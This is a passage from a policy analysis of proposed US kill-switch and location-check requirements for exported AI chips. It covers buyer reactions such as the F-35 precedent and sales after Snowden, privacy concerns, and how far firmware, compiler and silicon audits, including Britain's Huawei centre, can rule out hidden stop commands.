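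Nvidia can also influence how its customers run their businesses. The Financial Times reports that the company is telling data-centre partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese firms (cited in Stan, 2026, *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*). A Malaysian cloud company with mostly Chinese customers would have to find more non-Chinese customers or turn some Chinese ones away.

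European governments have talked more about leaving American suppliers. On 3 June 2026 the European Union launched a "tech sovereignty" initiative (ABC News, *European Union launches tech sovereignty initiative to boost chips, cloud and AI*, 2026). The proposals are meant to reduce dependence on foreign chips, AI and cloud services (Evertiq, *EU proposes Chips Act 2.0 and Cloud and AI Act*, 2026). They cover Asian as well as American suppliers and followed years of argument about cloud services and sanctions, so they are not a reaction to the Chip Security Act alone. At the end of June, with two of Anthropic's models still withdrawn under US export controls, Euronews ran an opinion article headlined *America can switch off the world's AI. Europe must adapt* (2026).

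In April 2025 Microsoft said it would contest in court any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe, and would write this promise into its contracts with European governments. It would still have to obey the order if it lost. Chip buyers could ask for a similar promise, along with a guarantee that the maker would never sign firmware that disables their chips. Nvidia has said publicly that its chips have no kill switches, but this statement gives buyers no such contractual right.

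### The F-35 "kill switch"

The F-35, an American stealth fighter, shows that a rumoured kill switch can trouble buyers even if nobody has found one. In March 2025 President Trump paused military aid to Ukraine, and European newspapers began asking whether Washington could switch off its allies' jets. A spokesman for the German defence company Hensoldt said the kill switch was "not just a rumor", according to EurAsian Times' *NO “Kill Switch” In F-35!*. Belgium's defence chief said he had no indication that a kill switch was possible, and the Swiss defence ministry said outsiders could not block its aircraft. The Pentagon's F-35 office then flatly denied that there was a kill switch, in a statement quoted in Breaking Defense's *No, there’s no ‘kill switch’* (2025).

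TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* also reports that there is no evidence of a kill switch, but argues that the United States could ground the jets by withholding support. Customers need an American-controlled computer network to order parts and load mission data. This data includes details of enemy air defences and helps pilots choose routes that avoid detection. Customers must also send many sealed electronic components to designated facilities for repair. Stacie Pettyjohn, a defence analyst at CNAS, told Breaking Defense that jets without software updates could fly but would be much more likely to be shot down.

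The denials did not satisfy Rasmus Jarlov, who chaired the Danish parliament's defence committee and had helped choose the F-35. He wrote on X that he did not know whether the jets had a kill switch and could not take the Americans' word that they did not. He could imagine the United States demanding Greenland and threatening to deactivate Denmark's weapons if it refused, so even the possibility of a switch made him regret the purchase.

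Governments nevertheless made very different decisions:

| Country | Decision | Other likely influences |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Committed to 16 of 88 jets and still reviewing the rest in October 2026 | A trade dispute, and an offer to build a Swedish fighter in Canada |
| Portugal | Its defence minister questioned buying the F-35 in March 2025 | Doubts about US support for NATO |
| Spain | Ruled out the F-35 in August 2025 | A European fighter project in which it is a partner |
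| Denmark | Agreed to buy 16 more in October 2025 | Drone flights over its territory, and 27 jets already ordered |
| United Kingdom and Belgium | Ordered 12 and 11 more | Earlier F-35 purchases |

*America's F-35 is stealthy in combat but lights up the radar* (Ma, Fortune, 2025) covers most of the 2025 decisions. *Canada Signed an Agreement to Buy 88 Lockheed Martin F-35A Fighter Jets* (Buckby, 2026) describes Canada's commitment, and *Canada Weighs Gripen* (Teige, 2026) reports that the defence minister was still reviewing the plan on 29 October. Denmark placed its order seven months after Jarlov's post and two weeks after unidentified drones entered Danish airspace, according to *Denmark to buy 16 more US-made F-35 fighters after drone flights* (AFP, 2025).

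Portugal's minister spoke of the "predictability of our allies" and did not blame a kill switch. Nobody can separate the effect of the kill-switch rumour from that of tariffs, local jobs and wider distrust of Washington, though the rumour probably gave buyers a concrete way to express that distrust. The countries that bought more F-35s already had some, while Portugal and Spain had not committed to any. This fits the buyer's calculation, because changing suppliers costs more after the first purchase, but six countries are too few to prove the pattern.

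In 2019 the United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme for buying a Russian air-defence system, and Turkey did not receive jets it had already paid for. Israel negotiated the right to fly outside the American network, install its own software and carry out its own heavy maintenance, a deal that TWZ says no other customer has. A large chip buyer might seek similar terms, but most neoclouds have much less bargaining power than Israel.

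### Privacy and civil liberties

In the debate over the Chip Security Act, many of the published privacy arguments have come from trade associations and think tanks. Civil-liberties groups are better known for their work on phones and encrypted messages than on AI chips, but their positions in earlier disputes suggest what they would object to in a mandated chip control.

In 2014 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, opposed a California bill requiring kill switches in smartphones to deter theft. EFF objected that the bill did not make clear who could activate the switch, and that criminals or the police might use it too. The concern about the police had some basis, since in 2011 a San Francisco transit agency cut mobile service in several stations to hinder a protest.

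The final California law addressed much of this objection. Owners could turn the feature off, and an existing law generally required officials to get a court order before interrupting someone's service. Congress could apply the same court-order rule to AI chips, but it could hardly let owners opt out, because smugglers would turn the feature off.

Another worry is that a government will find new uses for a control once it exists. Some technology policy experts have warned that even a location requirement could lead to more intrusive controls on chips, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips*. The June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act narrowed the bill by dropping the study of workload checks, but Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, which began as a maintenance tool, will also be used for government audits.

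Checking what chips compute would affect many lawful users. Tang and Tran explain how a customer could evade rules that apply only above a certain amount of rented computing. If the threshold were 10,000 chips, a customer could rent 1,000 from each of ten companies and stay below it at each one. To catch this customer, the government would have to lower the threshold to 1,000 or have cloud companies compare customers' payments, identities and hours of use. Most of the customers under scrutiny would then be researchers, start-ups and ordinary businesses.

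Several experts in the think tank's working group thought a well-chosen threshold could still leave nearly all of these users unaffected, since training a leading AI model takes far more computing than normal research. The memo also calls for clear limits on what data companies collect, how long they keep it and who may see it. It treats location checks as less intrusive, and mainly as a way to decide which chips to investigate first.

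Even in the United States, it is unclear when the government can force a chip maker to sign code. In February 2016 a judge ordered Apple to help the FBI get into a dead gunman's iPhone by writing software that removed some of the phone's protections. The phone would accept the software only if Apple signed it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation argued in court that forcing Apple to write and sign code violated its freedom of speech. The American Civil Liberties Union argued that the law behind the order, which dates from 1789, did not give courts this power. The FBI found another way into the phone and dropped the case, so no appeals court decided whether the government could force Apple to sign the software.

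Apple could fight in a US court, but a foreign company whose chips were disabled by mistake would have a harder time doing so. Congress has exempted decisions under the main export-control law from the statute normally used to challenge federal agencies in court. The Supreme Court also said in 2020 that foreigners outside US territory do not have rights under the US Constitution. The company could sue the chip maker in its own country, as Nayara did when Microsoft suspended its services, but the maker might answer that it had obeyed a lawful order. Advance notice and a quick, independent appeal would help. Letting the chips keep working until the appeal ends would protect the company more, though it would also give a smuggler time to use them.

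### The Semiconductor Industry Association's case

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the main US chip industry group, stated its opposition in the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (3 March 2026). Its president, John Neuffer, wrote that members oppose smuggling and comply with export controls, but cannot support "blanket mandates" for unproven chip features. He argued that rushing such mandates into law would be costly and complex, and could damage global trust in American chips and therefore the country's technological lead. He offered instead to keep working with the government to detect diversion.

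The objection about feasibility is much weaker now that Nvidia requires many foreign customers to use a location check. The statement also criticizes "on-chip mechanisms", but the version of the bill that a House committee passed three weeks later accepted on-site audits as well. Neuffer's point about testing is stronger, because a check that works on a few hundred chips could still produce many false alarms across millions. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress’ proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* adds that a flawed check could weaken security in allied countries that rely on American chips.

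The claim about trust is harder to dismiss, but the statement gives no evidence for it. Other trade associations explain how sales might fall. TechNet, which represents technology companies, argues that foreign governments might restrict American equipment merely because they believed the US government could see into their infrastructure, even if no user data left the country. Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council predicts in *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* that Chinese companies would market their chips as "tracking-free". He calls allies' existing fears about American technology "unfounded", but expects them to affect sales anyway.

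For now, Chinese chip makers may not have enough chips to take much of this business. The US rules of January 2026 would let China buy just under a million H200s, according to an estimate cited by Tang and Tran. That is more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make that year, and buyers in China would want most of the Chinese-made chips.

### What happened to sales after 2013

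American technology companies made similar predictions after June 2013, when the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden gave journalists secret documents about US surveillance. The years that followed are the best available test of the industry's claim.

It is unclear how much the NSA disclosures hurt Cisco's sales. In November 2013 the company reported that orders from emerging markets had fallen by 12% from a year earlier, including falls of 18% in China, India and Mexico, 25% in Brazil and 30% in Russia. Its chief executive, John Chambers, mainly blamed weak economies. Another executive said the disclosures were making some customers rethink their decisions but were not having a material effect. The photographs of NSA staff opening a Cisco box did not appear until the following May, so they could not have caused these falls. Cisco's total revenue fell from $48.6 billion in its 2013 financial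 year to $47.1 billion in 2014, then rose to $49.2 billion in 2015.

Forecasts for cloud companies were much gloomier. In August 2013 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, estimated that American providers could lose $21.5 billion to $35 billion over three years. It assumed they would lose 10% to 20% of the foreign market to rivals, and relied partly on a survey in which 10% of foreign respondents said they had cancelled a project with an American provider. An analyst at the research firm Forrester suggested losses could reach $180 billion if American customers left too.

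No loss on that scale is visible in the results of Amazon, the largest provider. Its cloud revenue almost quadrupled, from $3.1 billion in 2013 to $12.2 billion in 2016, and its American rivals Microsoft and Google also expanded abroad. All three might have grown even faster without the disclosures, but their growth shows that many customers who told a survey they were worried kept buying.

The losses are easier to see in government contracts. In December 2013 Brazil chose Saab's Gripen fighter over Boeing's F/A-18 in a deal worth about $4.5 billion, and a Brazilian official told Reuters that the NSA had ruined the American bid. Germany said in 2014 that it would end a government network contract with the US company Verizon, citing the surveillance. China's central government had 60 Cisco products on its approved purchasing list in 2012 and none by late 2014, according to Reuters, although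 China also wanted to help its own manufacturers.

Other effects took years to appear. In 2015 the European Union's highest court struck down an agreement that let companies send Europeans' personal data to the United States, partly because of the surveillance Snowden had revealed. The court struck down its replacement in 2020. American companies kept most of their European customers but faced years of legal uncertainty and extra compliance work.

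If AI chip buyers react to a location requirement as customers reacted to the NSA's surveillance, Nvidia would lose some government and military orders, and relatively few commercial ones at first. The reaction should be milder, though, because the NSA's surveillance was secret and collected the content of messages, while a published location check does neither. The reaction to a kill switch could be stronger, because it could stop a customer's business, which the NSA's surveillance did not do.

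### Sales that location checks might bring

Supporters of the Chip Security Act argue that it could increase American sales. Some lawmakers oppose selling more chips abroad because they fear that Chinese-owned subsidiaries will divert the chips to China, according to the June 2026 news report *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. If a company in Malaysia could prove that its chips had stayed in the country, the Commerce Department might approve orders that it would otherwise refuse. Such a buyer might gladly accept the loss of privacy, but one that could already get a licence easily would see only the drawbacks.

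Several companies signed a letter supporting the bill that month, including GeoComply, which specialises in location checks and could gain business from the law. Its support is therefore weak evidence of what chip buyers want. The bill does not guarantee a licence to buyers who accept the checks, and a foreign government could reasonably ask for that guarantee in return.

Supporters also point out that buyers already depend on Nvidia for drivers and security fixes, so a new control would not create their dependence. This argument works well for a simple location check, since the buyer's chips would keep running if the check failed. It is weaker for a kill switch, because a buyer whose chips stop has no time to look for another supplier.

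## Independent audits of firmware and source code

A buyer who does not want to rely on Nvidia's word can ask independent experts to examine the chips. In 2025 Chinese state media demanded "security proofs" from Nvidia without saying what would count, and a firmware audit is the obvious candidate. Auditors would want the source code that programmers write, because it is far easier to read than the finished firmware. But the chip runs only the binary, the machine instructions that a compiler produces from the source code, so much of the work in an audit is showing that the binary matches the source code.

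### The steps of an audit

Suppose that a cloud company wants to know whether its GPUs contain a hidden stop command. A full audit would have six steps.

| Step | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on the parts to examine and the attacks to look for | Nothing by itself | Anything outside the agreed scope |
| Inspect the source code | A plainly written stop command | A function disguised as a mistake |
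| Rebuild the binary from the source code | Missing or incomplete source code | A dishonest compiler |
| Compare the rebuilt binary with the one on delivered chips | Different firmware on the chips compared | Flaws in the source code, and changes to the circuits |
| Test chips bought at random | Tampering with a large share of chips | Tampering with a few chosen chips |
| Repeat after each update | A new function in the updates examined | The next update |

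Auditors inspecting the source code would trace every path an outside message could take to the instructions that halt the chip. This would probably reveal a stop command written by an honest programmer. A hostile programmer's command would be harder to find, since it could look like a mistake or a minor edit. Crypto AG's owners wanted weaknesses that would pass for human error, and the intruders at Juniper needed to change only a constant.

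Binary equivalence means that the binary rebuilt from the source code matches the delivered one. In the simplest case, auditors compute a fingerprint of each file and check that the two are identical. But builds of the same source code often differ because many compilers record the time or a folder name in the binary. The auditors must then remove or explain each difference. They also have to exclude the maker's digital signature from the comparison, because they cannot reproduce it without the signing key.

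To check the delivered firmware, auditors can copy it from the memory on the circuit board or have the chip report the firmware's fingerprint. Copying is more work, but a tampered chip could report a false fingerprint.

Random testing works well against tampering on a large scale. If a fraction f of the chips are altered, and the tests always recognise an altered chip, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of n is about:

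1 − (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>

If 1% of the chips in a large shipment have been altered, inspecting 300 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If an intelligence agency has altered only ten chips out of 10,000, the chance falls to 26%. A buyer worried about interdiction would therefore do better to inspect the chips meant for its most sensitive site than to sample the whole shipment at random.

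### Britain's Huawei centre

The longest public test of such an audit took place in Banbury, Oxfordshire. In November 2010 the Chinese telecoms company Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) there under an agreement with the British government. The centre's staff examined the source code and equipment that Huawei supplied to British phone networks.

Huawei owned the centre and funded it through a budget agreed each year. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, directed its work and arranged its employees' security clearances, at the level required of British intelligence officers. An oversight board supervised the centre from 2014, with the head of the NCSC as chair and a Huawei executive as deputy chair. The accountants Ernst & Young checked every year that Huawei's headquarters was not interfering.

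According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019), in 2018 the centre had 38 staff, completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to phone companies. One product was the software for a 4G base station, which connects mobile phones to the network. An early release contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four versions. Huawei later cut this to six copies, but the newer software still appeared to contain ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating back to 2006.

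Huawei required its programmers to use "safe" functions for copying data, which check that the data will fit. In the software for one board exposed to public networks, about 11% of the direct calls to one family of copying functions went to unsafe versions. In places, programmers had redefined a safe function's name so that it called the unsafe one. A reviewer who searched only for the forbidden names would have missed these calls.

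Matching the builds was even harder. Huawei supplied four products for the test, but by early 2019 the centre had managed a repeatable build of only one. No British phone company could use that build because it conflicted with other software versions. Some of Huawei's build machines held leftovers from earlier work, and some compilers could produce different binaries from the same source code. The board concluded that nobody could be confident that British networks were running the code the centre had read.

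This improved in 2020, when Huawei provided eight product builds that met the NCSC's requirements and promised to do the same for all the network products it sold in Britain, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021). The board nevertheless found no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software that year. These results are consistent because binary equivalence shows which code is running, but not how good it is.

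The NCSC did not believe that the Chinese state had caused the defects. This offers some reassurance about deliberate backdoors, but badly organised code also makes a backdoor easier to hide. The centre probably helped most by enabling British phone companies to learn about hundreds of weaknesses and press Huawei to fix them. An audit of Nvidia's firmware might help foreign buyers in the same way, even if it never settled the argument about kill switches.

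### Why Britain removed Huawei anyway

In January 2020 the British government decided to restrict Huawei's equipment but not ban it. The NCSC (2020) advised phone companies to keep Huawei out of the most sensitive parts of their networks and to use its equipment for no more than 35% of the rest of a 5G network. One reason was Huawei's poor engineering, and another was that China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 could let Beijing order the company to act against Britain. That risk would remain whatever the centre's staff found in the code.

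Britain went further in July 2020 because the United States had tightened its sanctions in May, so that Huawei could no longer obtain chips of its own design if their makers used American technology. The NCSC saw two lawful ways for Huawei to continue. It could redesign its products around other companies' processors, which the NCSC did not trust it to do safely, or it could try to replace the American design tools and factory equipment. The centre would then have had to examine new tools as well as new products, and the NCSC doubted that it could find enough staff.

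The sanctions also threatened the audit directly. The centre was then part of Huawei's British company, which was also under US sanctions, so Huawei might have been unable to send it equipment or binaries. Huawei moved the centre into a separate company that November.

The government told phone companies to stop buying Huawei 5G equipment after the end of 2020 and to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, also named the sanctions as a main factor in the reversal. The US had been pressing British ministers to exclude Huawei for some time, so the technical reasons may not be the whole explanation. But the NCSC did not justify the change by saying the centre had found a backdoor.

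A foreign audit of American AI chips would be even more exposed to a change in US law. Detailed design data for advanced chips falls under export controls, so Nvidia would probably need a licence to show it to auditors in China, and the Commerce Department could refuse.

### Kaspersky and Microsoft

The Russian antivirus company Kaspersky lost the American market despite giving outsiders a good deal of access. It lists transparency centres in 13 cities, including Zurich and Bogotá, where customers and regulators can review its source code, software updates and threat-detection rules. According to an assessment that Kaspersky publicised, visitors can also check that its builds match the versions it releases. The company also moved some data processing to Switzerland and hired outside auditors.

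The US Commerce Department banned Kaspersky's antivirus and cybersecurity products in June 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) argued that Russian law obliges Kaspersky to help the security services, which the company did not dispute. Antivirus software has full access to a computer, so Russia could use Kaspersky's updates to plant malware, or withhold them to leave chosen customers exposed. Kaspersky proposed changes to its American operations and further technical safeguards, but the department judged them inadequate, partly because staff in Russia would still have had access. New sales had to stop on 20 July and updates on 29 September.

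The published reasoning is about what Russia could make the company do, and does not depend on anyone having found a backdoor. China's internet regulator could apply much of the same reasoning to Nvidia and the United States, particularly since Jensen Huang has told the Senate that Nvidia will comply fully with US policy. But antivirus software reads a customer's files and often updates itself several times a day, whereas a data centre can usually decide when to install GPU firmware. American companies also have more scope than Russian ones to fight their government in court. These differences make the risk from Nvidia smaller, but an audit would not remove it.

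Microsoft has offered governments access for longer, with fewer political conflicts. More than 40 countries and international organisations belong to its *Government Security Program*. Their officials can view selected source code for Windows and other products on a read-only website, or study it more closely at four secure centres.

In 2003, China's IT security certification body opened a laboratory in Beijing for reviewing Windows source code, and seven other Chinese organisations also gained access, according to Microsoft's *China Information Technology Security Certification Center Source Code Review Lab Opened* (2003). Microsoft later announced a transparency centre in the city (*New Beijing Transparency Center announced*).

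In 2014, China's central procurement agency excluded Windows 8 from new government computers, even though Chinese engineers had been reviewing Microsoft's source code for more than a decade. Reading the code may have reassured the engineers about particular features, but their government still did not want to depend on an American supplier. Nvidia could expect a similar result if it opened its firmware to Chinese reviewers.

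### What outsiders can examine in Nvidia's chips

| Part | Open or closed | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel driver on the host computer | Open source | Read it, change it and run their own build |
| Nvidia's other driver software | Mostly closed | Watch what it does and sends |
| Firmware on the GPU | Closed and signed | Compare copies, or try to decode the binary |
| Circuits | Secret | Photograph the inside of a sample |

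The kernel driver is the part of the driver that runs with the operating system's highest privileges. Nvidia first published an open-source version in 2022, and Armstrong (2024) announced in *NVIDIA Transitions Fully Towards Open-Source GPU Kernel Modules* that the company was moving to it fully. According to Nvidia's documentation, chips from the Blackwell family onwards work only with the open-source version.

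Nvidia's open driver cannot run a GPU without closed firmware from the same release, according to the instructions packaged by Debian, a Linux project. This firmware runs on the GSP, a small processor inside the GPU. *Open Source?* (2025), a comment by cypherpunks2 on the Linux news site LWN, pointed out that Nvidia had moved much of the low-level control code into the firmware. An auditor can therefore read the commands that the host sends to the GPU, but not the code that controls how the GPU responds. A hidden stop command would more likely be in the firmware than in the open driver.

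Nvidia shows little sign of publishing the source code for the rest of its driver software. In a forum discussion, *Clarifying 560 series drivers' open sourced'ness vs kernel-module-type=proprietary*, someone replying for the company said they knew of no plans to do so.

An auditor could still see closed code under a confidentiality agreement. The Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware, has run a programme for such reviews, called SAFE, since 2023. The group's *OCP S.A.F.E. Program* lists GPUs among the devices whose firmware needs checking. The maker hires an approved reviewer, and the two first write a threat model, a list of the attacks the device should withstand. According to Microsoft, which helped set up the programme, the reviewer then examines the firmware, including where the code came from, and signs a statement about it.

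A SAFE review does not produce a pass or fail result. NCC Group, a British security company that carries out these reviews, says a review shows only that someone examined the firmware by a common method. Until recently, SAFE also gave device makers little guidance on what to build. In January 2026, the Open Compute Project added SOLID, a set of security requirements for specific types of device, as Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* explains.

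IOActive (2026), another reviewer, says that the maker receives a confidential final report and the public gets a short signed one. The short report identifies the reviewed firmware by its fingerprint, so an operator can check whether its own devices run the same version. A buyer worried about state interference would also want to see the threat model. If it covers only criminals and rogue employees, the reviewer may not have considered an order from the maker's government.

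As of December 2026, no independent audit of an Nvidia data-centre GPU's complete firmware appears to be public. A confidential audit may exist, but it would not help a foreign buyer who cannot read it.

Nvidia also helped to develop Caliptra, with AMD, Google and Microsoft. Caliptra is an open design for a chip's root of trust, the block that checks the first firmware and holds the chip's identity. Anyone can inspect it, because its developers publish both the firmware and the code that describes the circuits. A second generation adds digital signatures meant to withstand quantum computers.

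Caliptra could make it much easier to examine how a chip verifies its firmware. But it is a small block in a large processor, and a stop command could be elsewhere on the chip. Its published design also cannot prove that a factory followed it, or that a particular GPU contains the block. Nvidia announced the Hopper chip family, which includes the H20, in March 2022, months before Caliptra became public.

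### Dishonest compilers

Even a perfect match between source code and binary can mislead. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained why in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. His attack has three stages:

1. The attacker changes a compiler so that, whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password.
2. The attacker makes the compiler recognise its own source code as well, and add both changes to any new compiler that it builds.
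3. The attacker compiles this version once, then deletes the changes from the source code.

The source code of both programs is now clean, but every compiler built with the compromised one also inserts the hidden code. If Nvidia gave auditors a compiler like this, they could read all of the firmware's source code, rebuild it and get an exact match with the shipped binary, because both binaries would contain the same hidden function.

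David A. Wheeler, a software engineer, later developed a defence he called diverse double-compiling. Auditors take the suspect compiler's source code and build it with an unrelated compiler. They then use the resulting compiler to build the same source code again. If the final binary is identical to the suspect compiler, a hidden trick of Thompson's kind could survive only if the unrelated compiler contained it too. The test needs the compiler's source code and repeatable builds, which Huawei struggled to produce. The test would be easier if the chip maker used a widely available open-source compiler.

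### Changes in the silicon

Software audits also depend on the circuits carrying out the firmware's instructions faithfully. A hidden circuit could halt the chip when it received a rare signal, regardless of the firmware.

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested how well researchers could find altered circuits. The red team made 40 small changes to the design files for four real chips, with features of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres, so that the files no longer matched the chips. The blue team did not know where the changes were. It removed the chips' layers, photographed the circuits with an electron microscope, and used software to compare the images with the altered files.

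The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes. The three it missed were all on the 28-nanometre chip, the smallest of the four sizes. The software also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million standard cells, the small ready-made circuits that designers assemble into a chip.

These results are encouraging for older chips but carry over poorly to AI chips. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors, and its manufacturer uses a much finer process, which it markets as 4-nanometre class. Suppose that the H100 had one cell for every ten transistors, or 8 billion cells. At the study's rate of false alarms, the number of places to recheck would be:

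8 billion × 500 / 1.5 million ≈ 2.7 million

Better software would reduce that number, and finer details would probably increase it. The inspection also destroys the sample, so it provides no certainty about the chips the buyer keeps.

Some changes barely alter a circuit's shape. In 2013, a group including Christof Paar showed that a factory could sabotage transistors by changing their dopants, the impurities that control how silicon conducts. Ordinary images of the wiring would look normal. Other researchers later made such changes visible with an electron microscope, but this took extra work. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) examines whether standard cells are suited to hidden changes.

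Comparing a chip to its design files can reveal tampering by a factory or an intelligence agency that altered the chip without Nvidia's help, but it would miss a function that Nvidia had put into the design, because the chip and the files would match. This is the biggest gap for a buyer worried about the issuing state. To close it, the auditors would need to review the code from which Nvidia generates its circuits. IOActive recommends this kind of review for a chip's security blocks, along with physical attacks on samples.

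### Whom buyers would accept as auditor

A Chinese buyer would probably want a Chinese laboratory to do the audit, and the Chinese government might insist on one. The US government would have reason to object, because an auditor who looks for backdoors also learns about ordinary flaws that a spy agency could exploit. Microsoft acted on a similar concern in July 2025, when it restricted early warnings about flaws in its software for companies in countries that require them to report such flaws to the government, which would include China. It made the change after investigating whether a leak had helped hackers, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025).

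European buyers could use a SAFE reviewer, or ask a national agency such as Germany's BSI to supervise a centre like the one in Banbury. They might want the auditors and equipment to be in Europe, since an American laboratory could face the same legal orders as Nvidia. The Banbury centre belongs to the company whose products it examines, which SAFE does not allow, so a centre like it would need a different owner to count as a SAFE reviewer.

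An American buyer would worry less about orders from Washington and more about flaws, or about tampering in Asian factories. A private American laboratory with government clearances would probably satisfy that buyer, but it would do little to persuade Beijing.

Repeatable builds would reduce the need to agree on one auditor. If Nvidia gave the same source code to a German and an American laboratory, each could build the firmware and publish its fingerprint. If the fingerprints matched, a buyer would know that both laboratories had examined the same version. The laboratories might still disagree about whether a suspicious piece of code was a backdoor or a mistake.

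### The next update

Suppose all these steps went well, and in January auditors reported that they had found no stop command in version 10 of an Nvidia GPU's firmware. In March the US government orders Nvidia to add one. Nvidia writes version 11 and signs it with the usual key, so the chips accept it. The January report is still accurate, but it describes firmware the chips no longer run.

An operator can protect itself by keeping a list of the fingerprints of audited firmware and installing only versions that match. This would also expose a special version sent to a single customer, if the auditors publish the fingerprints and the chip reports its own accurately. SAFE lets reviewers examine only what has changed since the last version, which makes repeat audits quicker.

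If version 11 of the firmware also fixes a flaw that criminals are exploiting, and the new review takes six weeks, the operator must spend those weeks running either version 10 with the known flaw or version 11 without an audit. Nvidia could also end support for version 10, or the government could tell Nvidia to withhold version 11 from that customer.

Buyers could get stronger protection if the auditor held one of several keys needed to approve firmware, because Nvidia could not issue an update alone. The US government would have to allow that arrangement, and it could later forbid Nvidia to sell chips that depended on a foreign auditor's approval. Chips already delivered would keep the protection, but only if Nvidia had built the requirement for the auditor's key into the silicon, where no update could remove it.
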